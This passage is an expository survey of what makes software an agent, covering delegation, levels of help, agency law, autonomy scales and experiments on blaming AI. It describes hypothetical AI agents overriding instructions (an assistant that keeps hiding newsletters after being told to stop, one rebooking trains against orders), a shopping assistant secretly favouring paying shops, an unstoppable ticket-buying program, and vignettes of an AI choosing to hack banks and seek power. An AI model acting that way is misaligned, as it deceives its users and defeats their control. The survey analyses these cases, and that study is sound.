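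A user can also set the do-it threshold so high that no prediction reaches it. After a few months the clerk might predict the right folder nearly every time and still move nothing. *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbour Methods for Interface Agents* (Payne, Edwards and Green, 1997) describes an agent that learns a profile of its user by observation and then gives advice. MYCIN, the expert system for infections, also gave advice but had no authority to treat anyone, so by Croft's definition it seems not to be an agent, however good its advice. Arguably, though, giving advice is itself a task, and a hospital might authorise a program to do it. Authority is always for a particular task, so whether MYCIN counts as an agent depends on which task one has in mind.

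A program that moves between machines on the internet can have skill and authority without responsiveness. Franklin and Graesser remark that its user may be unable to call it back. Suppose the program is good at buying concert tickets and has access to its client's bank account. If the client falls ill and has no way to tell it, it will keep buying tickets.

Other writers have also separated authority from skill. A white paper from the company Crystaliz, quoted by Franklin and Graesser, called an agent's "autonomous execution" and its reasoning about its domain "two orthogonal concepts", meaning that neither determines the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy need not follow from capability and that developers can choose it deliberately. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists competencies and authority as separate faculties, and *When Intelligence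 Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent that exceeds its authority from one that lacks the capability for its task. The distinction matters in practice because a client who finds a message in the wrong folder needs to know whether to train the assistant or restrict it.

A sensible client would still base an agent's authority on its skill. Maes and Kozierok warned against giving users an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the start, citing the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman's argument that such an agent would make users feel they had lost control. They preferred an agent whose abilities grow gradually, so users have time to learn how it makes decisions.

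Competency and amenability are harder to separate. Learning from mistakes is part of an agent's amenability, but it also increases the agent's competency by making it better at its task.

### Whose authorization counts?

The phrase "authorized to act for another" in Croft's definition seems to exclude computer viruses, which Franklin and Graesser count as agents. Croft doesn't discuss viruses, but anyone who thinks of an agent as a representative would probably see the exclusion as an advantage, since a virus doesn't represent the owner of the machine it infects.

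But a virus may have another client, the person who wrote and released it. If it was written to collect passwords, for example, it does so with that person's full approval. If the client's approval is enough, such a virus is authorized to act for another. It might lack amenability, since many viruses are beyond anyone's control once they spread, but a virus that responded to its author's commands would have that too.

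To exclude viruses reliably, Croft's definition of an agent would have to require authorization from someone entitled to give it, such as the owner of the machine. His remarks on mobile agents suggest that he saw the issue. He thought systems for running them were rare because accepting a foreign agent onto one's server requires so much trust. The server's owner must therefore give permission separately from the client, but Croft's definition doesn't mention this.

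If entitlement matters, nobody can tell from a program's code whether it is an agent. A network administrator might release a program that copies itself across a company's computers to install a security fix, and an intruder might release an identical program on the same network. Only the administrator's would be an agent. People already treat human representatives this way. Someone who signs a contract in your name is your agent if you authorised it and may be a fraud if you didn't, even if the signatures look the same. The distinction is less helpful to a security engineer who wants to predict what the program will do, because the two programs are the same for that purpose. Franklin and Graesser's definition does not distinguish between them.

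### Taking orders and adapting unprompted

Amenability is the most troublesome of Croft's terms because it covers both being open to the client's control and adapting by oneself. In software agents without AI, it is almost entirely control, as a human reads the program's report and changes the settings. For intelligent software agents, Croft describes self-monitoring, learning and inference, and doesn't mention control options. Using one term for both makes it easy to miss that intelligent agents adapt more than simple ones but may be less open to control, since Croft also expects that people may never review their new rules.

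Control and adaptation are separate properties of an agent. An Oval user can change any rule at any time, but the rules never change by themselves, whereas a learning agent adapts constantly and may be hard to instruct. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, found a mild case of this in the MIT mail agents. Users could give those agents "rules" only as made-up examples, which the agents treated like cases they had actually observed. An instruction was therefore more evidence about the user's habits, and older cases could outweigh it. Someone who orders an assistant never to delete mail from the accountant intends a rule, not evidence about past habits. Maes and Kozierok had themselves called the treatment of made-up examples an unresolved question.

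Fleming and Cohen proposed a design that combines control with adaptation. Suppose an agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in the David folder and messages about a hockey pool in the Hockey folder. David Fleming then sends a message about the hockey pool. Two similar past messages favour the David folder, with a combined score of 2.272, and two others favour the Hockey folder, with 2.201. An MIT agent would choose the David folder with very low confidence and would probably do nothing, leaving the user to notice. Fleming and Cohen's agent can show the user both options, with the scores and reasons for each. If the user picks the Hockey folder, the agent proposes two rules, one for hockey messages from David Fleming and one for hockey messages from anybody. The user can accept or edit either, or reject both. Because this design interrupts the user more often, the user also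 sets a "bother" threshold, which limits how readily the agent asks.

No such design removes the conflict when an agent infers that the client's instructions are mistaken. Suppose a user tells an assistant to stop hiding newsletters, but two years of mail suggest that the user never reads them and answers other messages faster when newsletters are hidden. An assistant that obeys is amenable in the sense of being open to control, but one that keeps hiding them could also be amenable in the sense of pursuing goals that the client can't express well. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Donald Norman, a writer on design, described the popular image of agents as automatons doing tasks "thought to be for our benefit, but not necessarily to our liking". Croft's definition doesn't settle whether the client's control or the client's unstated goals should take priority.

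The legal definition of an agent more clearly separates serving the client from being under the client's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes it as requiring an agent to act both on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". AI safety researchers also have their own term for openness to correction, "corrigibility".

### Competence, benevolence and compliance

Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues (2005) later wrote in *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* that, at its simplest, trust in an agent depends on how people judge its competence, its benevolence, and how quickly and reliably someone can bring it into compliance when things go wrong.

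Competence corresponds closely to Croft's competency. Delegacy has no counterpart, which makes sense because trust is a reason for giving an agent authority, and someone can hold authority without deserving it. Croft's amenability combines benevolence and compliance. A shopping assistant that favours shops which pay its maker may stop as soon as its user tells it to, so it is compliant but not benevolent. The ticket-buying program is loosely benevolent, in that it pursues what its client asked for, but nobody can make it comply. Under Croft's definition both simply have poor amenability, although fixing the first problem requires a different assistant and fixing the second requires a way to stop the program.

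Adaptation doesn't belong to any one of the three factors. It can make an agent more competent, but it can also make one less trustworthy, as when an assistant gets better at steering its user towards certain shops.

Benevolence is probably the hardest of the three for a client to judge, since the shopping assistant's recommendations may look honest even if they aren't. A client who is unsure of an agent's benevolence can still rely on compliance if there is time to step in. Croft expected intelligent software agents to plan and react at superhuman speed, which would leave the client little time to intervene.

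## Acting for someone else: delegation and authority

Croft defined an agent by its authority to act for another, but he didn't explain how one party comes to act for another or how much the client leaves the agent to decide. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 symposium paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, offered a theory of both. In their theory, a client delegates when she needs or would like someone else's action and makes it part of her own plan. She delegates a task, which consists of an action and its intended result.

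A client can delegate a task to another party without that party knowing. Suppose a program on an office computer copies a shared folder every night, and an employee saves her report there because she wants a backup. She is relying on the program, but she has not asked it to do anything, and it would have copied the folder anyway. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. Only the client needs to have beliefs and goals, so she could delegate weakly to a thermostat. In strict delegation, the client makes a request and the other party accepts it. Each then knows that the client wants the result and is relying on the other party, which has committed itself to achieving it.

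Strict delegation is closer to what people usually mean by representation, but it's hard to say whether a program like Maes and Kozierok's mail agent can take part in it. The program files messages for its user, but it doesn't believe that the user wants this unless its stored cases and confidence scores count as beliefs. Whether they do is part of the earlier dispute about describing programs in mental terms.

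### How much the client leaves open

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish a real collaborator from a simple tool. A collaborator looks after the client's interests, which can mean doing less than she expected or going beyond her request. They argue that agents will be most useful where the client lacks up-to-date local knowledge, expertise or the ability to react in time. In such cases she couldn't specify the whole task even if she wanted to. They also reject the idea that people will delegate to software mainly to escape boring work.

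Suppose a client has a meeting in Leeds at noon on Tuesday. If she tells her assistant to book a particular seat on the 9:00 train, this is close delegation, because she has specified everything and the assistant only has to carry it out. If she says "get me to Leeds by noon", this is open delegation, because she has specified only the result and the assistant has to find a plan. She can also leave open whether to act at all, as in "if the trains look bad, book me a hotel for Monday night", where the assistant has to decide what counts as bad.

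Somebody may also need to check that the booking went through. The client can do this herself, leave it to the assistant, ask a third party or skip the check. She gives the assistant more autonomy by leaving more of the task open, handing over more decisions or giving up more of the checking. These can vary separately, so a client might let her assistant choose any train but insist on seeing the ticket.

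### Five levels of help

An agent that accepts a task can also interpret it more or less generously. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help, which the Leeds trip can illustrate. Suppose the client asks for the 9:00 train.

- Literal help: the assistant books the 9:00.
- Overhelp: it books the 9:00 and also a train home, which she will need but didn't mention.
- Critical help: it finds that the 9:00 will probably arrive late and books the 8:30 instead, which achieves the result she wanted by a different action.
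- Critical overhelp: it books the 8:30 and the train home.
- Hyper-critical help: it sees that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning, books no train, and asks whether she can join the meeting by video. It neither does what she asked nor gets her to Leeds, because it is serving an interest she had overlooked.

The level of help depends on the request as well as on what the assistant does. If the client had said "get me to Leeds by noon", booking the 8:30 would have been literal help. The higher levels also require more information about the client. The assistant can book the 9:00 without the reason for her trip, but it needs her arrival deadline to substitute another train safely.

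Falcone and Castelfranchi identify a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. The better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less "quickly and passively" it obeys, and the more likely the client is to get something she didn't expect. They argue for this from the structure of delegation and give no measurements. It seems right for critical help, since an assistant has to recognise a better train before it can book one against instructions. But a capable agent could propose the 8:30 train and wait for an answer, which takes longer but leaves the decision to the client.

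They call the resulting disputes "collaborative conflicts", because the agent causes them by trying to help. The 8:30 may upset the rest of her plan, for instance if a colleague was going to brief her on the 9:00. She may know that the 8:30 is usually even later. Or she may be happy with the train but think that a booking assistant has no business changing her instructions. They argue that such conflicts are normally easy to settle, because the client expects some initiative and has entitled the agent to take it. By "entitled" they mean that both know she is committed not to object.

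This helps with a case that Croft's definition left unsettled, in which the assistant keeps hiding newsletters after its user has told it to stop. Once the user objects, the assistant is no longer entitled to hide them, even if it is right about what he reads.

By design, the theory excludes agents with their own goals, so it explains little about a shopping assistant that favours the shops that pay its maker.

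### What the law requires of an agent

In law, the person an agent acts for is called the principal. *Agent* (Reagle, 1999) quotes the definition in the 1958 edition of the Restatement of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on the subject. The 2006 edition, the Restatement (Third), keeps its main elements. The agent acts on the principal's behalf and under her control, and both must consent to this. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent has a duty to act primarily for the principal's benefit.

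Legal agency, like strict delegation, requires both parties to agree, but a legal agent can also change the principal's legal position with third parties. When a band's booking agent accepts a date from a club within her authority, the band owes the club a concert. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) stresses that agency law protects third parties, such as the club, as well as principals, such as the band.

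*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sets out the agent's duties. The agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within its authority, which covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. It must interpret instructions reasonably, sometimes asking what they mean, and tell the principal relevant facts. Under the duty of loyalty, it must not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or exploit confidential information. The agent must therefore do more than follow instructions literally, but it may not help in every way it can. For example, a human assistant would probably have the authority to book the 8:30 after the 9:00 was cancelled, but probably not to withdraw her employer from the meeting without asking.

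A program can't be an agent in this sense because the definition requires a person, meaning a human being, a government, or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. According to a comment in the Restatement (Third), a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Neither the mail-sorting assistant nor the language-model coding agent is therefore an agent under this definition.

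Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites only one article in support. Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule should change. John Fischer argued in 1997 that if someone uses a computer the way she would use a human agent, the law should treat it the same way. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggested that the case for applying agency law grows with a program's autonomy. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops helping just when autonomy becomes a problem. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so treating a program as an agent could excuse its user when the program does something unexpected.

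Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to give him. Before a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. If a chatbot is merely an instrument, the airline is responsible for what the chatbot told the customer.

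A program can still help make agreements without being a legal agent, but it may be unclear what its user consented to. Reagle worked through an example from P3P, an experimental web standard for privacy. A user, Alice, tells her P3P agent what personal data she will release and for what purposes. The agent compares her preferences with each site's stated practices, then accepts, refuses or asks her to decide. The site can't tell whether Alice just approved the agreement, approved agreements of that kind months ago, or told the agent to follow a consumer magazine's recommendations.

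Reagle thought it premature to ask whether a software agent has intentions, and wanted lawyers to consider how it might fail its user. The user might not know what she wants, the agent might record her wishes badly, or it might record them well but apply them with poor results. The P3P specification required the agent to act for its user alone. This is a stricter standard of loyalty than the law's, which lets a human lawyer have many clients as long as their interests don't conflict.

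### Two ways of using agency law

Kolt uses agency law to think about AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly, as do Desai and Riedl. They disagree with Kolt about what to do where agency law fails.

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, or how far the agent may go in marketing it. The agent will soon know more about the business than the user does, and it may pass parts of the work to other agents. These problems are familiar from human agents, whose legal duties give developers some idea of what to aim for.

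The usual remedies for agency problems carry over less well to software. Employers pay commissions because people want money, but a program values a bonus only if someone builds it to. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program built to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Monitoring is difficult if the agent works faster than anyone can follow, and fines and prison don't deter something that values neither money nor freedom. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, since AI agents frequently fail through lack of competence. That objection should weaken as agents improve, but the problems with monitoring and punishment should remain.

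Kolt concludes that AI agents need new legal and technical infrastructure, including better records of what they do and rules about who is liable. He also doubts that an agent should be loyal only to its user, because a perfectly loyal agent could harm other people.

Desai and Riedl find these proposals too vague for engineers to implement. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for ways software can avoid them. Their main example is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A company can tell a human buyer not to spend more than $500, but it may not learn that she disobeyed until the bill arrives. An API can reject any order above that limit. They also propose training AI models to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, concepts they find missing from computer science's theory of agents.

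The API addresses part of the problem well by limiting what an agent can do, but an agent's authority is usually narrower than what the API allows. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who says a fiduciary is allowed to use her power for fewer purposes than she could. A travel site's API has to accept a booking for the 8:30 as readily as one for the 9:00, because it has no information about which one the client would want. Desai and Riedl's second proposal is meant to address this gap, but it depends on how well the training works.

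### When agents delegate to other agents

Most of these accounts concentrate on one client and one agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider chains in which a person delegates to an AI agent, which delegates to other agents or to people. They argue that besides splitting up the task, the delegator has to transfer authority, settle who is responsible and accountable, make its intent clear, and have some reason to trust whoever takes the work. They propose a framework for doing this but have not tested it as a whole.

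In this framework, the delegator first divides the task into pieces that can each be checked, a step called contract-first decomposition. For example, "make the website better" would have to be divided into smaller pieces, such as code with automated tests. Agents and people then bid for the pieces, much as machines did in the contract net of 1980. But the bidders here may serve different owners, so the delegator checks their credentials and agrees on a contract that covers monitoring, payment and penalties. If a worker falls behind or fails a check, the delegator can reassign the work. The delegator skips these steps for small, routine and low-risk tasks, because negotiating would take more effort than the task justifies.

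Each agent in a delegation chain passes on only part of its authority. Suppose the client's assistant hires a booking agent for the Leeds trip, and the booking agent hires a payment agent. The payment agent should get permission to charge for one ticket, not access to the client's whole account. Each agent is accountable to the one that hired it. The booking agent checks the payment agent's work and signs a statement saying so. The assistant checks both that statement and the booking agent's own work. If the payment agent charges twice, the assistant holds the booking agent liable, and the booking agent has to recover the money from the payment agent.

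Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone follows without thinking about them. Current AI systems have a wide zone, since they generally comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may pass on a slightly distorted version of the request without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue for agents that can recognise an ambiguous request and challenge it or ask a human. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Both measures slow the work down, and people who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them without reading them.

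Under the framework, agents deposit money before they start and lose it if the work proves bad, which is meant to make penalties effective. This partly answers Kolt's worry about enforcement. The money presumably comes from an agent's owner, who can feel the loss and fix or withdraw the program. In that case, the penalty works because a person is accountable, and it does little if nobody can find the owner or the harm is much larger than the deposit.

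### Whom people hold responsible

The law treats a program as an instrument, but people may not judge it that way when it causes harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. Each participant read a short story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. In some versions, the AI instead told a human to make money, and the human did the hacking. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how well each party could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

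The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user left to the AI. In one version the user told it to make money by hacking banks. In another the user only told it to make money, and it chose the hacking. In the last, it decided for itself to seek power and then money. These were the average ratings:

| What the AI decided | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
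|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means only | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Both goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People's judgments reversed when the user stopped specifying the means, which is roughly the step from close to open delegation. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains the change, but the user's intentions changed at the same step, because only the user in the first version asked for a crime. The last two versions are a better test of autonomy because the user is innocent in both, and their causal ratings did not differ significantly. Carro and Lagnado also support their explanation by comparing their first version with an earlier study by other researchers, in which one human told another to do harm. People in that study generally saw the human who carried out the harm as the cause, while people in the first version picked the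 human who gave the order over the AI that obeyed it.

The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack banks and the human obeyed, participants rated the human above 80 for causality and the AI below 60. So when both parties knowingly took part in the crime, people held the human more responsible whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack banks, the human's rating rose above 90, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice.

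The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and so held the user less responsible, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave him a causality rating of 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system. The two ratings came from separate experiments, and participants in the later one were about eight years older on average, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, people may see a user as less responsible for a harm because more programs stood between his request and the result, even if he asked for the same thing.

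## What autonomy means in these definitions

Carro and Lagnado suggested that people judged the AI by its autonomy, and nearly every definition of an agent requires autonomy. In a 1999 chapter on intelligent agents, Wooldridge wrote that researchers agree autonomy is central to agency but agree on little else, and he called autonomy "a somewhat tricky concept to tie down precisely". Writers on agents use the word in at least five senses.

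### Running without a person

In the simplest sense, a program is autonomous if it works without anyone stepping in. Russell and Norvig mention this sense in a footnote, giving the example of an "autonomous land vehicle", and say they mean something stronger. The simplest sense is easy to satisfy. Wooldridge describes xbiff, a small Unix program that watches a user's mailbox and changes an icon when there is unread mail. It can run all day without anyone touching it, and so can a scheduled batch job, which Foner mentioned only to mock products that were barely autonomous.

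Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, point out that this sense of autonomy suits a single program with a single user. When many agents work together, an agent may be far removed from any human, and it could be free of human control while taking all its orders from another program. Some researchers therefore require freedom from control by any other agent, human or not.

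### Control over one's own state and actions

The weak notion of agency also requires an agent to have "some kind of control" over its actions and internal state. Wooldridge explains this by comparing agents with the objects of object-oriented programming, which combine data with procedures, called methods, that work on the data. For example, an object that represents a bank account keeps its balance private, so other parts of the program can't change it directly. But it also has a public "withdraw" method, which other objects can run whenever they like. The object therefore controls its state but not its behaviour, whereas an agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it.

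According to ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001), a conventional object does nothing until something calls it, while an agent can check its surroundings for events and start work by itself.

The contrast is less sharp in actual code. A "withdraw" method can check the balance and refuse an overdraft, so the method runs but the caller gets no money. An agent also has to run some code to decide whether to refuse. The difference seems to be that the account refuses because the request breaks a fixed condition, while an agent might refuse because the request would interfere with one of its goals.

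### Having goals of one's own

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, objected that researchers were using "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. They separated the two in a hierarchy, which they wrote in Z, a specification language based on set theory:

- An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about.
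- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals.

An object in this hierarchy only has to satisfy someone's goal to be an agent. A coffee cup on a table is just an object until someone fills it, when it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. The cup satisfies this goal without literally having one itself. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea has to work out whether it is still serving somebody before clearing it away. This takes the representative sense of "agent" about as far as it can go, since the cup does hardly anything.

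If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno therefore say that some agents must generate their own goals, and they call these agents autonomous. In *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (1996), they give the example of a person who uses a terminal to run a program that searches a database for a library book. The terminal, the program and the database all serve a goal that the person generated. They don't cooperate with the person, because cooperation requires the ability to refuse. A secretary does cooperate, because a secretary could stop helping at any point.

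Motivations are distinct from the goals they produce. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (maintaining its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres, but it may decide to recharge when its battery runs low, or to pause when it is about to overheat. The robot is autonomous because nobody gives it these goals at the time. Autonomy in this sense has no degrees, and ordinary programs are agents that lack it because they can't generate goals.

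Huber (1999), in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, objected that an agent would still count as autonomous even though an outsider could completely dominate its motivations. The robot illustrates the problem, since its "achievement" is doing the factory's work.

The line between motivations and goals is also blurry. Luck and d'Inverno say that a motivation, unlike a goal, isn't a describable state of affairs in the environment. But the robot's hunger is about its power level, which their definition of the environment covers because it includes the features of everything in the environment. Hunger therefore looks like a permanent goal, much like a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. The robot differs from the thermostat mainly in having several such goals that compete. Huber reports that Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay had made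 this the test of autonomy in 1991. They required a system to have several top-level goals, including some that it has to maintain rather than achieve once, and to be free to choose between them, regardless of where the goals came from.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later acknowledged in *Autonomy* that much practical work treats autonomy as independence from others, which does have degrees. They accepted independence as a useful approximation of autonomy but insisted that the two are different. For example, a woman who decides to move house and hires a removal firm depends on the firm, but she still made the decision to move herself.

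### Learning instead of relying on the designer

Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". In their example, a clock's owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had known about the trip, it could have built in a mechanism to reset the clock at the right moment. The clock would then show the right time, but the intelligence would belong to its designer.

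Russell and Norvig sometimes describe autonomy as paying attention to percepts (what the agent senses), which would make a thermostat somewhat autonomous. But they also consider an agent that looks up every action in a table its designer filled in, with an entry for each possible history of percepts. This agent's behaviour depends entirely on what it senses, yet they write that it has "no autonomy at all", because the designer has already worked out the best actions. Autonomy in their sense must therefore require learning as well as sensing.

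Russell and Norvig want agents to be autonomous because an agent that relies on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions are wrong. A later edition of their textbook gives the example of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check it, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. It will repeat this dozens of times without changing its plan. Russell and Norvig don't ask for complete autonomy from the start, since an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random.

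This sense is still influential. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents and found that many relied on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy. That account is an odd choice if the worry is a lack of human oversight, because a program that never learns can still do damage unsupervised.

### Freedom from particular influences

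Barber and Martin suggest that people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of its goals matters. A thermostat keeps a room at the set temperature by itself, but it doesn't choose the setting. Barber and Martin therefore measure autonomy separately for each goal, as the degree to which an agent decides how to pursue that goal without intervention from other agents.

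No agent is free from every influence, so Barber and Martin distinguish three kinds. Suppose an assistant has to get its client to Leeds by noon. A strike may cancel the trains, which changes the assistant's environment. A colleague may tell it that the 9:00 is usually late, which changes its beliefs. Or the client may order it to book the 8:30, which makes the decision for it. Only the order reduces its autonomy in their main sense. They admit the three can be hard to tell apart, particularly for someone who doesn't know how the agent works inside.

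Huber disagrees about beliefs. He wanted to distinguish gullible agents from those that check what they hear, and he worked with agents that have explicit beliefs, goals, intentions (plans they have committed to) and capabilities (a library of plans they could use). For each of these structures, he counts the steps of reasoning and representation on the shortest route from an outside influence. A score of zero means outsiders can control the structure directly, and an infinite score means they can't affect it at all. JAM, an architecture Huber had built, scored 3 for intentions and 1 for everything else. The low scores came from an optional procedure called the Observer, which can change beliefs, goals and plans on every cycle.

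If the Leeds assistant chooses its own trains but believes every e-mail that says a train is cancelled, Barber and Martin could call it highly autonomous in choosing trains, while Huber would give it a low score for beliefs. Huber's view seems more useful to anyone worried about fraud, since a false e-mail can steer the assistant as effectively as an order. But his score is only a count of steps, so a step that lets everything through raises it as much as a careful check does. Huber concedes that adding steps just to raise the score would bring no real benefit.

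### Programs that have one kind of autonomy and not another

Five examples are enough to separate all five senses:

- A payroll job starts by itself on a set day each month.
- Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk has learned its user's habits, but the user has set its "do-it" threshold so high that it can only make suggestions.
- Luck and d'Inverno's robot generates its own goals, but an operator has to approve every movement.
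- A warehouse robot takes step-by-step orders from a scheduling program.
- A calendar program turns down meetings that would leave its owner too little time to finish a report.

| | Runs without a person | Can refuse requests | Has its own goals | Relies on learning | Free from direction in its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll job | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supervised mail clerk | No | No | No | Yes | No |
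| Supervised factory robot | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Warehouse robot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Calendar program | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

For any two columns, at least one row has a "yes" in one and a "no" in the other, so no two senses are equivalent. The last entry for the payroll job is debatable because the job's programmer fixed every step in advance. But a thermostat's designer did the same, and Barber and Martin still say the thermostat maintains the temperature autonomously.

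### Autonomy as a design choice

Engineers often have to decide how much autonomy to give an agent. In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) distinguish what an agent can do from what it may or must do. They wanted people to be able to change an agent's permissions while it runs, without rewriting its code, and to keep those permissions within what the agent can probably achieve. They argue that more autonomy isn't always better, and compare an unsophisticated agent with too much freedom to an unsupervised child in rush-hour traffic.

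In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. To show that the level doesn't depend on capability, they use the same AI model, tools and computer at every level, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

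1. Operator: the user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent does the research but asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment, request changes or pause it, but can't take over.
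4. Approver: the agent shows the user its plan without asking for feedback. It stops only when it needs something, such as a password, or when an action requires approval.
5. Observer: the agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to mean whatever prompts an action. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by taking away tools or by requiring it to consult someone.

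Measuring an agent's level is harder than describing it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running it. Feng and colleagues reply that code alone doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. They suggest letting the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually adding help until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But the test can't distinguish an agent that fails alone because its developers made it wait for approval from one that isn't good enough at the task. It therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

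### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, based on how much of a program the AI model controls. Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle e-mails from customers. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's draft reply. At the second, the model chooses whether a message goes to refunds or deliveries. At the third, it chooses a function, such as looking up an order, and fills in the order number. At the fourth, a multi-step agent keeps choosing actions until it decides to stop. At the top level, a fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

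The two scales can rank the same agent differently. If a person approves every piece of code an agent writes before it runs, the agent is at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but no higher than the approver level on Feng's. An agent that uses only a fixed set of functions but gives its user no control except an off-switch is at the highest level of Feng's scale but one level below the top of Mitchell's.

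Mitchell and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each step up the scale transfers control from people to the system.
2. As people give up control, risks to safety, security and privacy grow, and errors can compound.
3. Greater autonomy also brings benefits, such as more help with less effort, but full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.
4. Developers should therefore build agents that leave people some control, and not fully autonomous ones.

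They support the second premise by examining 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, using research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. This gives a structured judgement about what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. Their most specific point about the top step is the security risk that an agent writing its own code may open a route to outsiders that nobody anticipated. At the lower steps, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

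The third premise matters most. If rising risk were enough to rule out an agent, it would count against every level of autonomy above the lowest. The scope of the conclusion is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in their text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale omits the constraints. By the scale alone, an ordinary coding agent is already fully autonomous, even if it can only change files in one folder.

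Feng and colleagues cite this argument and agree that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. If the information is too complex for the user to understand, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. And if the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, its mistakes can't affect the outside world.

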